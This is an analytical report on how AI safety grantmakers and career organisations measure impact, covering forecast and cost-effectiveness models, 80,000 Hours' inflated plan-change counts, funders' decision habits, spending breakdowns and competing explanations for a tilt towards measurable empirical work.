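|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians sign its statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 31 | 31 |
| Thane Ruthenis: a recognised safety group adopts his theoretical agenda | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 13 | 65 |
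| Abram Demski: two safety groups adopt his theoretical research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 76 |
| AI Safety Camp: recognised groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 200 |
| Transluce: two AI labs or safety institutes document using its tools | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 10 | 5 |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite its journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 18 |

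ControlAI has the largest gain of all 18 proposals, but both theorists gain more per dollar. Neither ranking shows which grant is best, because 250 signatures and two groups adopting a theory are different achievements, a point *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* makes about its own ranking. The gains also depend on the thresholds chosen. The Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI, gains only three points because its outcome will probably happen anyway. If the forecaster had asked about ten citations instead of two, the money might have appeared to make more difference.

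The value of preparatory work depends on what others do with it, so uptake by others is a better unit than hours or views. But FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* counts only public uptake. It reports that many leading labs and government institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, yet Transluce scores low because the forecast requires two of them to name the tools in an official evaluation, which they rarely do. A researcher's advice that an official follows privately would not count either. The exercise also excluded Mox, a shared workspace, and *Doom Debates*, a show for the public, because neither fits the outcome being forecast. Nobody can check the forecasts fully until the end of 2028.

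Other modellers have tried to estimate something closer to the final benefit. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that one more early-career researcher does as much good as donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities. The calculation multiplies assumptions about the level of AI risk, how far research can reduce it, whether someone else would have done the job and how many people are at stake. Its author calls the inputs very conservative but says the results depend heavily on some that nobody knows.

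Dickens (2026) faced the same choice of unit in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* and calculated two answers. The first compares how much progress a dollar buys on alignment in general and on making AI systems treat animals well. Dickens points out that this isn't enough to set priorities, because a dollar could buy a lot of progress on a problem that hardly matters. The second compares how much a dollar spent on each kind of work improves animals' lives. A donor could act on that answer, but it depends on views about the moral value of different beings and about the far future.

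### What judgement can restore, and what funders did

CAIS and Abramovitch both expect people to correct their models. CAIS presents its models as support for decisions and says that a programme with a low score may still deserve a place in a portfolio. Abramovitch invited donors to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

But weights can only rescale work that the unit already counts. A donor who thinks conceptual research is badly undervalued can raise its relevance from 1 to 100, which multiplies its QARYs by 100. The policy adviser has zero QARYs, so no weight can raise the adviser's total. To include the adviser, the donor has to make a separate estimate and choose an exchange rate, or decide without a common unit. Chen decided without one when he defended *Doom Debates*, which had done badly in the rankings. He argued that its interview with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of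 the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was valuable because it gave the field legitimacy and put Buterin's views on record, even if few people watched it.

No grant is publicly known to have resulted from the QARY figures. CAIS said it had used the models to help evaluate its own programmes. A commenter asked whether it had changed its mix of programmes as a result, but there is no public answer. Before it published the score for its online summer course, only 19 QARYs per $1 million, CAIS had already replaced the course with one it expected to be more cost-effective.

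The YouTube estimate came closer to influencing spending. Abramovitch wrote that it should not cause large shifts in funding, but Harris expected it to be a useful comparison for some applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* justified a three-month programme for 20 people on the grounds that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure left out the quality weights that had caused so much argument.

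The estimate of viewer-minutes per dollar probably didn't lead to the Frame Fellowship, which trained 11 video-makers and other communicators in San Francisco from January to March 2026. Chen, who co-founded the fellowship, had said in Manifund's own version of the estimate, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Austin and Abramovitch), that videos were already among the platform's most popular projects and that he might run a creator fellowship at Mox. His co-founder, Singh (2026), in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, attributes the idea to his experience of organising campaigns with creators and doesn't mention viewer-minutes per dollar.

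Singh reports many counts, including more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks. One of the 11 fellows was Trazzi, whose clips had scored 1.8 QAVM per dollar in Chen's estimate, but Singh lists him among the successes mainly for organising a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of three AI companies.

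## Organisations that tracked career changes, papers and policy mentions

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has counted its own results for more than ten years and published many of the errors it found in those counts. Technical AI safety was its largest focus in 2017, and since early 2025 it has concentrated on helping people work on the risks of highly capable AI, though it also covers other topics.

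### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes". At first, these were people whose confidence in a career path, cause or next step had shifted by 20% or more because of its advice. That was hard to measure, so in 2015 it adopted the simpler test described in its *New definition of a significant plan change*. A change now counted if someone said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to alter their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Every year or two, a separate evaluation addressed the harder question of how much of that impact would have happened anyway.

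An organisation can easily raise its count of career changes by including small ones. 80,000 Hours (2016) aimed for 50 plan changes a month by October 2016 and recorded more than 200 that month. In October 2015 it had begun to weight each change by its expected impact, to make it harder to increase the total by adding many minor changes. It called the weighted total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" and quoted the monthly figure when asking for donations.

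The first ratings were 0.1, 1 and 10. Staff added 100 and 1,000 in 2017 and later dropped 0.1. The table paraphrases examples that 80,000 Hours (2019) gave in the appendix to its 2018 review.

| Rating | Typical change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging a tenth of one's income to charity, or switching degree subject with no clear result yet |
| 10 | Starting a graduate degree with the aim of working on AI safety |
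| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or at OpenAI |
| 1,000 | Similar to 100, but with about ten times the impact (recorded once by the end of 2018) |

Staff already adjusted the ratings for the counterfactual. They marked a career change down if they thought it might have happened without them, or if the person would probably have reached the same job a few years later. The discount could be less than 20% of the value or more than 80%, depending on the case.

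### The target to triple the total

80,000 Hours set out to triple its monthly weighted total of career changes during 2016, and did so by November. Most of the growth came from small changes, even though larger ones carried more weight. The yearly figures in its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) imply that changes rated 1 supplied about 77% of the extra points in 2016, and changes rated 10 about 12%.

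| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes rated 0.1 | 90 | 793 | 728 |
| Changes rated 1 | 144 | 653 | 632 |
| Changes rated 10 | 11 | 19 | 50 |
| Points with the original weights | 263 | 922 | 1,205 |
| Points if each change rated 10 counts as 100 | 1,253 | 2,632 | 5,705 |

Staff decided that large changes were in short supply and that they should concentrate on those in 2017. But they also set a target of tripling the total again, and the two goals conflicted. People took about two years on average between joining the newsletter and making a change rated 10, so work on large changes would show few results within the year. Many of the projects in the annual plan were better suited to producing changes rated 1. In June, staff dropped the target, which they would have missed, and aimed instead for 40 changes rated 10, of which they recorded 50.

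They had also come to think that a change rated 10 might be worth 100 times as much as one rated 1. The last row of the table applies that weight to every change rated 10. With the original weights, the total grew by 251% in 2016 and 31% in 2017, so 2016, the year of small changes, looks far better. With the higher weight, it grew by 110% and 117%. Anyone who used the totals to judge which strategy had worked would have been relying on a guess about the weight.

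One person's career change could also greatly affect the total. Staff valued all the changes recorded by November 2017 at about $54 million in equivalent donations, and $20 million of that came from the single change rated 1,000. They thought that a year earlier they would have valued it at about $3 million.

The shift towards research careers made 80,000 Hours' results less visible, at least for a while. In 2016, staff judged that 72% of the people who had made large career changes were already having an impact. In 2017 the figure was 40%, because more of them were starting graduate degrees. More than 15 people were in graduate school aiming to do technical AI safety research because of the organisation, but only one had published a paper on AI safety, so a funder who judged the programme by papers that year would have missed the rest.

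### What Ajeya Cotra found

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had spent $3.2 million and 27 years of staff time over its history, and had recorded about 6,000 points for career changes (80,000 Hours, 2019). The donors and researchers it asked typically valued a change rated 100 points at $1 million to $3 million in donations. It warned that the true value could be significantly lower.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then contacted some of the people whose career changes were rated most valuable in the 2018 review. She asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some said it had played a much smaller role than the review suggested. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

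80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes overrating its effect on some people's careers as the most important mistake the organisation found out about in 2019. Staff re-examined their earlier claims, and five changes formerly rated 100 or more failed the new standard. The 2018 review had listed 21 in that range. Staff had too readily believed they had changed the long-term direction of someone's career, especially if the person already had ties to effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, in which other groups also help people change careers. Staff had also overvalued cases where they only sped up a change, because they ignored the skills and credentials the person would have gained in the meantime.

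Overestimating the value of a career change by a factor of two matters less when that value is compared with money spent than with staff time. The organisation's totals imply a cost of about $53,000 per 100 points, although its review gives $45,000. If a change rated 100 was really worth $500,000 instead of $1 million, it still returned more than nine times the money spent. The margin in staff time is much smaller. Staff thought that a typical change rated 100 added at least a year of work about as valuable as their own, and producing one had taken them 0.45 years. If the true gain was half a year, they had barely broken even before counting the money.

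### Two new measures

In 2019 the organisation spent roughly one year of a full-time employee's time building two replacements. For its "top plan changes", staff investigate the few cases they expect to account for most of the value. They interview the person who changed plans and others who can assess that person's work, then estimate how many extra years of labour the change added to important problems, adjusted for impact. This resembles the QARY, but staff apply it to individual careers after the change has happened. 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said a third party had conducted one year's interviews so that people would feel less pressure to be generous.

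The "criteria-based plan change" is quicker to assess and covers more people. It counts anyone who took a different job or graduate course and would have had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the organisation had increased their impact. Staff found that 266 met the criteria and 19 were highly impressive cases of counterfactual impact. If all 266 were at the 30% threshold, the organisation would have caused about 80 of the changes.

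A forum commenter, Vaidehi, asked how much these measures informed strategy. The person who had run the organisation's impact evaluation until the previous year replied that no metric was strong enough to rely on the way a company relies on revenue. The closest was the estimate of extra working years, but it took hundreds of hours to produce, arrived years late and captured only a small fraction of the organisation's impact. Raters often disagreed with one another and could disagree with their own earlier scores. The evaluator preferred to weigh the case studies alongside several surveys, data on how people used the services, and impressions of the quality of the work.

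Because no single number determines the conclusion, it is harder to manipulate. It is also harder for outsiders to check, particularly as the case studies are confidential.

### Inflated figures and distorted priorities

80,000 Hours clearly overestimated its impact, but there is less evidence that this led it to do the wrong work. If it had overestimated every programme's impact by a factor of two, the ranking of its programmes would not have changed, though it could have looked better than other groups competing for the same grant. The error was probably not uniform, since it was larger for people already involved in effective altruism, whom 80,000 Hours mainly coached.

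The best evidence of distorted priorities is from early 2017. Staff said they would have been more effective for several months if they had thought more about their plans and metrics. For instance, they would have moved sooner from general career advice to specialist articles. They also suspected that using a scale that stopped at 10 had drawn attention away from the largest career changes, which might have required more original research, but they weren't sure this had been a mistake.

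In 2019 they identified a broader omission. They had focused on career changes and skill shortages, and had paid little attention to their own effect on the culture of effective altruism. They thought it plausible that this effect would matter more in the long run, although it was hard to measure. This is close to what critics mean by measurability bias, but staff also had other reasons for the choice, including a belief that other organisations were better placed to guide the community.

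The weighted total sometimes improved decisions. In 2017, staff found that one-to-one coaching earned more points per hour than workshops, and many more changes rated 10, so they stopped giving workshops. Too little measurement led to a mistake in April 2019, when they took the newsletter appeal off their home page because they assumed it attracted uninterested readers. Sign-ups were down about 40% for roughly eight months before anyone checked and found that the readers it had attracted opened the emails about as often as other subscribers.

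Staff eventually concluded that the weighted total had not been useful to many donors and had often not helped much with setting priorities. If they were right, it can't have distorted much, but staff had spent a lot of time on it.

80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million after an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that its adverts were not a cost-effective way to attract the most promising people. It had spent $4.8 million on online adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years (80,000 Hours, 2025), and the results had generally met or exceeded expectations. Its newsletter list grew from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024.

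### Training and placement programmes

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that a survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements through the 80,000 Hours job board. The organisation's running tally of placements includes places on fellowships such as MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Both 80,000 Hours and MATS could therefore count the same person as a success if that person finds MATS through the board, completes it and then joins a research group.

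Surveying employers avoids some of the flattery in surveys of grateful alumni. In the same survey, 45 organisations gave usable answers, and about 21% of their top candidates had come from the job board. But employers can't say whether those candidates would have found the vacancy somewhere else. The organisation's headhunting service is stricter, counting a lead only if a hiring manager contacts someone they had not known about. Between 2023 and mid-2025 the service ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference.

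Impact Academy, which ran a career fellowship called Future Academy, based its method partly on the 80,000 Hours ratings. Schmidt, in *Description of primary metric [External]*, explains that staff score each fellow's expected career contribution before and after the programme, on a scale that runs from below 0 to 1,000. They then multiply the difference by their estimate of the programme's influence:

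score = (contribution after − contribution before) × influence

The programme's influence on a fellow can be rated 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Alice, a hypothetical fellow, starts at 2 and finishes at 10 because she is now applying for junior jobs in an important field. Her gain of 8 adds 0.8 to the programme's total if the programme was "somewhat" responsible (0.1), or 4 if it was "substantially" responsible (0.5). A programme with 20 fellows like Alice would score 16 or 80, depending on which rating its staff chose.

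That choice depends partly on the fellows' own estimates, and Cotra's interviews give a reason to distrust such estimates. Staff also give the second score when the programme ends, although Schmidt expects most of the impact to become visible only after a year or two. Alice's 10 is therefore largely a forecast by people whose programme benefits from a high score.

Such forecasts can be wrong. In its 2025 report, High Impact Professionals (HIP), which helps people move into higher-impact careers, removed a few career moves that it had counted earlier but that never happened. Few readers of an older report would notice the correction.

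The cost per person also depends on which costs a programme counts. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that its coaching and articles produced a career change rated 10 for about $8,100. When it added the value of what its staff could have done instead, the figure rose to $42,000. A training programme could report either kind of figure as its cost per researcher, so a funder comparing two programmes would need to know which kind each had used.

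It is harder to tell how funders used these figures. Coefficient Giving made a grant that extended HIP's funding by two years, but that doesn't show that HIP's published counts were the reason. For 80,000 Hours, an analyst at the largest funder did her own interviews, and the foundation kept funding the organisation afterwards. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry, the foundation's grants had passed $9.8 million by March 2022. 80,000 Hours offered detailed case studies to people considering gifts of more than $100,000. Smaller donors had only the public totals and a few short examples, so they may have relied more on the inflated figures than the foundation did.

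### Policy mentions and private influence

Policy groups can count the briefings they give, the official documents that mention them and the recommendations that governments adopt. A briefing shows that an official made time for the group, but not that the advice was used. The ignored memo to the US National Security Council, for example, would rank highly in any count of access. A mention shows that whoever wrote the document had come across the group's work, perhaps after deciding what to write. An adopted recommendation is better evidence of influence, but the wording may have been in the draft before the group suggested it.

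Rethink Priorities (2025), a research organisation that works on AI among other causes, mainly reports what it has produced and the immediate effects. Its final impact is hard to measure because it works through other organisations. It was developing a system to track the later effects of its work and planned to present results in 2026.

Better tracking would not settle who deserves the credit. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an imaginary woman, Sally, who makes a career change worth 50 units. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both groups, each can truthfully claim the full 50 units, because she would not have made the change without it, and their claims add up to 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim any units, because she would have made the change without it.

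Policy groups can therefore get too little credit as well as too much. If either of two groups could have persuaded a minister to add a testing requirement to a bill without the other, a funder who pays only for counterfactual impact pays neither. If both groups then close, the next requirement may not be added. 80,000 Hours knew its system had this flaw but had not found a better system.

Work that contributes to a policy can begin years before the policy exists. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Cullen, who had been considering corporate law as a way to earn money for charity. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made some introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer at GovAI. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this path quite unlikely without the advice. If a government later cited one of Cullen's papers, GovAI could record a policy mention. 80,000 Hours would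 already have recorded a career change, but the people who arranged the introductions would probably have recorded nothing.

Counting mentions can also rank a less influential group above a more influential one that keeps quiet to protect its relationships. For example, an official might change a draft rule after a private call with one think tank, then cite another think tank's report as background.

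Funders sometimes hear about such cases and can't publish them either. Coefficient Giving reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it had finished one major case study of its impact and was working on several shorter ones, covering grants that had plausibly led to significant results. It kept the studies internal, in many cases because they drew on frank conversations with grantees and other people in the field. Its grantmakers could use that evidence, but outside donors would see only the published counts.

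## How AI safety funders decide and where the money goes

Staff at Coefficient Giving calculate an expected return for every large grant they make in global health. They and most other AI safety funders describe their AI grants in much looser terms. The simplest criticism of measurability bias, that funders rank projects by calculated impact per dollar and so favor those with countable results, therefore doesn't describe the field well.

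### A number for a tuberculosis trial

Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the foundation's basic formula:

return = benefit per year × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost

Staff express benefits in dollars, where one dollar is the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On this scale, an extra year of healthy life is worth about $100,000. A grant generally has to return slightly more than 2,000 times its cost. Staff may try several sets of assumptions, but they settle on one best guess so they can compare programmes.

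Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) includes a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff assumed that 3.3 million patients would take the drug if it worked and that their death rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points. That would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, worth $54 billion. They expected the grant to bring this benefit forward by one year, gave the trials a 40% chance of success, and put the full cost at $7 million:

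$54 billion × 0.4 ÷ $7 million ≈ 3,000

More than a year later, staff thought a 30% chance and a three-year speed-up would have been better guesses. Those two changes alone would more than double the result. Staff would also now allow 18 years instead of 8 for the drug to reach patients, which would lower the result somewhat.

The foundation will apply its formula to uncertain inputs and distant results, including research projects that might fail. But the calculation starts from a known number of tuberculosis deaths, and AI risk has no equivalent figure.

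Staff reviewed about 1,000 of their own predictions about grants and found that events they had given a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. Both guides say that staff don't decide by calculation alone and also consider a grantee's leadership and track record.

### How funders choose AI grants

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that an extra dollar should do roughly as much good in any of the foundation's funds, and that it should fund whatever clears its cost-effectiveness bar. Its AI grantmakers use this language too. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in a comment under his own post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), that some good groups still lack money because extra funds would do good but not enough to clear "our ROI bar". Neither he nor Berger gives that bar a figure or a unit for AI work,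 and an outsider can't tell whether grantmakers use a spreadsheet or an impression to judge if a grant clears it.

The daily work lukeprog describes mostly involves judging people and what the field lacks. His colleagues answer applications, renew past grants, and increasingly decide what new organisation ought to exist and look for someone to found it. A commenter, Buhl, had the impression that these grantmakers spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views of why a grant would work. Julian Hazell, who makes grants at the same organisation, replied that AI safety funders in general had become less demanding about such investigations over the previous year.

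A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, told Trazzi that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates, although its method differs from GiveWell's. Longview's total giving to AI risk reduction rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of public information about funders. If Longview's estimates leave out value that is hard to measure, the omission could now affect how a lot of money is spent.

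The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, relies on part-time recommenders. Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been one, says they investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars based on "common-sense models", for example that an organisation seems good and underfunded.

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in 2026. EA Funds, its parent organisation, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each. The fund handled 100 to 200 grants a year with the equivalent of roughly one full-time person, which left little time for modelling. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving.

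Governments may feel more pressure to show results. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant scheme for alignment research. Honig's findings on aid agencies suggest that officials who answer to a parliament will want targets they can report. A commenter under lukeprog's post, who knows grant programmes in other fields, mentioned government schemes with painful audits and success rates below 5%. But governments can also fund speculative research. ARIA, a British agency created to fund high-risk science, has put about $74 million into a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

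Abramovitch and Austin complain that cost-effectiveness calculations are rare in AI safety, and that public comparisons of the results of different kinds of work are hard to find. They allow that funders may make such calculations privately. Replying to Trazzi, Austin Chen gave a plausible reason why funders don't publish them. Open Philanthropy and Longview will get their money whether or not they publish, so an analysis would bring them little except criticism. Claire Zabel added that few small and medium-sized donors would act on such estimates.

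If measurability bias affects most AI safety grants, it probably does so through grantmakers' judgement, most likely when they decide on renewals. lukeprog says his colleagues try especially hard to expand the best-performing past grantees. That may favour training programmes over preparatory work, which often has no visible results by the renewal date.

### Where the money goes

Nobody publishes a full breakdown of AI safety spending. The broadest attempt is *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one person's dataset of events and grants from 2005 to June 2026. It assigns each grant to a research direction, or "track".

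| Track | Itemised grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million | 43% |
| Evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) | $96.7 million | 13% |
| Interpretability (studying the inside of AI systems) | $1.0 million | 0.1% |
| All other tracks, including governance and AI control | $256.2 million | 34% |
| No specific track | $83.6 million | 11% |

The field-building and evaluations totals are weaker support for the critics than they first appear. Field-building produces trainees and evaluations produce scores, but both totals include large sums for government bodies. The field-building total includes the British government's AI taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. In the dataset, the institute, the taskforce and the Alignment Project together account for about $159 million, which is almost half of the field-building category if all of it is counted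 there. Much of that money pays for a government body that tests AI systems, not for courses. About two thirds of the evaluations money funds the Canadian, Australian and European AI offices.

The interpretability figure of $1 million in two decades is even less reliable. The dataset very likely misses most of the grants. Some went to organisations as general support, and AI companies pay for much of the research themselves. If the figure were accurate, it would be good evidence against measurability bias, because interpretability researchers publish a great deal and a funder who favoured papers should have given them plenty of money.

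Outside counts of Coefficient Giving's grants miss much of its spending. The foundation reports that it gave $46 million to technical AI safety in 2024, whereas *A genealogy of AI safety* records about $28 million. For 2025 it reports $157 million across more than 200 grants, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found only 184 grants for that year in the public list for the foundation's entire AI fund, which also covers governance. Some grants must be unpublished or filed elsewhere.

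For 2026, lukeprog expected about $1 billion in AI grants from the foundation's main donor, Good Ventures. That is more than the dataset records for all funders over 21 years, so the 2026 portfolio could look quite different from the table.

Even a complete list of grants would be hard to sort by type of work. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, showed $2,995,207 to GovAI for general support and $441,613 for field-building. GovAI both does research and trains people, so anyone compiling totals has to guess how to split the general support grant. The list also included $2.32 million for advocacy by Global Shield and $615,000 for a university project on cryptographic methods for auditing AI systems.

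*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts SFF's money more carefully by cause, but does not divide the AI money between research, policy and training. The analyst read the websites of all 89 organisations that SFF recommended that year. Groups that clearly worked mainly on AI accounted for $28.2 million, or $30.6 million with those that did some AI work. The midpoint is 86% of the total.

### Counting research instead of money

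The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 papers and posts by research agenda. Adding up its entries, without the separate lists for AI companies, gives this division:

| Type of technical work | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping, monitoring or controlling the behaviour of AI systems | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
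| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many agents, and whose values AI should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Other | 38 | 5% |

Empirical work dominates. Sparse coding, a single interpretability technique, has 44 entries, while agent foundations, the attempt to define basic ideas such as agency mathematically, has ten.

These counts are a poor guide to effort, though. A theorist may publish one long argument while an experimental group publishes five papers, and the same paper can appear under more than one agenda. The reviewers concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. They spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from the company AE Studio found that three of its entries had invented titles. The review also leaves out policy and strategy and does not collect funding figures, according to its *Methodology*.

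The largest gap in these sources is spending inside AI companies. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. If each costs an employer $500,000 a year, which is probably low, the companies spend at least $250 million a year on this one agenda, more than Coefficient Giving gave to all technical safety work in 2025. The companies would fund much of this work even if they had no interest in preventing catastrophe, because customers want models that behave well. Including company spending therefore makes the overall portfolio more empirical than the one philanthropists chose.

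A type of work can also lose share without shrinking. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy make up 67% of recorded events for 2005–2013 and 6% for 2024–2026. Excluding grants, there are nine events in the first period and 82 in the last, so the shares amount to about six events and about five in a much shorter period. The dataset covers recent years in more detail, so these counts can't show whether theoretical work grew. But they are consistent with a field that added a lot of empirical work without abandoning its earlier work.

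### Six other explanations

Even if better data confirmed the tilt towards empirical work and training, measurability bias would be only one of several possible explanations. Most of the others involve no error, and the explanations differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | What it predicts beyond the tilt |
|---|---|
| Too few good applicants | Funders accept conceptual proposals as readily as others, but receive few |
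| Short timelines | Slow work loses money even if it is easy to measure, and fast work gains even if it is hard to measure |
| Real tractability | Money follows changes in what researchers can achieve |
| Grantmakers' backgrounds | The portfolio changes when the staff change |
| Scarce grantmaking time | Small grants lose out, whatever their subject |
| Legal limits on political spending | Money for lobbying and elections comes from other sources and is missing from grant records |

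The most detailed evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. The foundation starred eight areas that its staff were especially eager to fund. Nearly all of these involve experiments on existing AI systems, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave. The foundation also used a dagger to mark three areas with a high bar for funding, and encouraged people who could work on other topics to do so. Two of those three, conceptual research on AI risks and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, are probably the hardest areas on the list to assess.

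Other details fit less well with a measurability bias. The third dagger went to designing AI systems that are easier to understand, where applicants were supposed to build a working model that others could test. Benchmarks for interpretability, which are meant to make progress measurable, got no star. A star went to estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to find by sampling, a fairly mathematical problem, and a theoretical area on how models generalise had no dagger.

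A high bar isn't necessarily a mistake. The careful funder in the earlier model also set a higher bar for conceptual projects, because the estimates for them were noisier. Open Philanthropy gives a different reason for its preferences, saying that the list is biased towards areas its evaluators know. It doesn't claim that those areas are the most important.

That statement supports the explanation based on grantmakers' backgrounds. Familiarity and measurability are hard to separate, because a reviewer who has run experiments will also find experiments easier to judge. Staff changes could help separate them. Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who had all worked on big-picture AI strategy at the foundation, left in 2025. If backgrounds matter most and these three had influenced grants, support for conceptual work should fall after their departure. Berger says the foundation now needs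 more researchers who can turn such work into funding plans, so it may replace some of that expertise.

The supply of applicants constrains funders. lukeprog says that many critical gaps have not attracted good applications. His examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. Both would produce countable output, so funders can struggle to spend money even on measurable work. Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was so severe, and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The reply was that such groups might be trying to diversify their funders, might not meet funders' standards, or might be waiting for a grantmaker to have time.

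However, a shortage of conceptual applicants would be weak evidence that funders are blameless. People who read the 2025 call learned that conceptual topics faced a high bar, so some presumably proposed something else or did not apply. The foundation would then have received few conceptual proposals partly because of its own preference.

Coefficient Giving attributes the growth in its technical grants to tractability. Berger writes that more capable AI systems had made empirical safety work more tractable by early 2025, and that progress now depended mainly on money and talent rather than on finding useful research approaches. This is plausible, because newer systems show more of the behaviour that researchers want to study. But the same change also made results easier to measure, so empirical funding would be expected to rise in 2025 whether tractability or measurability drove the grants.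 The jump from $46 million to $157 million is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Short timelines should reduce funding for slow work, whether or not anyone can measure it, and increase funding for advocacy and relationships with officials, which can produce results within a year or two but are hard to assess. No source breaks down 2025 or 2026 spending well enough to check this. The foundation's statements about its plans are mixed. Its leaders have given more attention to short timelines, yet Berger would rather build organisations that can grow in 2027 and 2028 than maximise AI grants in 2026. In the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research can take decades to become useful, but still thought there might be enough time for it to matter.

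Scarce grantmaking time may explain more of the measurability bias than critics allow. lukeprog expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. Spread across 1,800 working hours, that is about $17,000 an hour. At that rate, a $150,000 grant warrants about nine hours of attention and a $5 million grant about 300. Nine hours is enough to renew funding for a course that has run three times, but probably too little to tell whether two unknown researchers have a deep idea or a confused one. Conceptual researchers often work alone or in pairs and don't need $5 million, so they could lose out even if every grantmaker valued their work correctly.

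This explanation distinctively predicts that small measurable projects should also have trouble getting funded. Some evidence supports this. EA Funds says many institutional funders don't make grants of around $25,000, whatever the project. The Transformative AI Fund aims to fill that gap but started with only about $1 million.

Legal limits matter mainly for advocacy. In the United States, a private foundation pays a heavy tax on grants earmarked for lobbying, and charities may not support candidates. Donors who want to influence legislation or elections can spend their own money through other channels, which grant databases don't cover. A low figure for political work in these databases could therefore understate what donors spend on it. The limits still allow some advocacy, as the grant to Global Shield shows.

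Growth in public funding also tends to reduce advocacy's share of the total, even if private donors change nothing, because a government is unlikely to pay campaigners to lobby it, however well they could document their results. Government bodies supplied roughly 44% of the itemised grants in *A genealogy of AI safety*, nearly all of it since 2023.

Coefficient Giving could run a better test with the applications to its 2025 call, which it described as partly an experiment to learn about demand. Staff could compare the conceptual projects that barely cleared a high bar with the experimental projects that barely cleared a lower one. If the bar for conceptual work was too high, the conceptual projects should turn out better on average. The comparison has to use borderline cases because a few outstanding grants could raise either average regardless of where the bar was set. Someone would also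 have to judge how well the conceptual projects turned out, preferably without knowing which had produced the most papers.

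## Testimony from researchers and advocates about neglected work

No funder is known to have published a comparison of its borderline grants, so outsiders learn about neglected work mostly from people who do it or have sought funding for it. The most detailed complaints come from John Wentworth about hard alignment problems, Wei Dai about problems that leaders don't understand, and Jason Green-Lowe about political advocacy.

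### Hard problems and easy ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth claims that most alignment researchers work where progress is easy rather than where it is needed. He doesn't support this with a count of projects. He mostly takes the claim as given, says he isn't trying to convince readers who doubt it, and spends the post explaining how the field came to be this way.

Funders play a small part in his explanation, and he mainly proposes recruiting different people, with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. He thinks people usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools. One commenter blamed money more, and thought the incentives around Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic mattered about as much as the causes he emphasized.

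A physics PhD student replied that they might be the sort of person Wentworth wanted. They had no research idea of their own, and the only way into the field they knew of was applying to MATS, which they feared would lead them to the work he was criticising. If many newcomers are in that position, a funder who pays for training places could be steering them towards easy problems without turning down a conceptual proposal.

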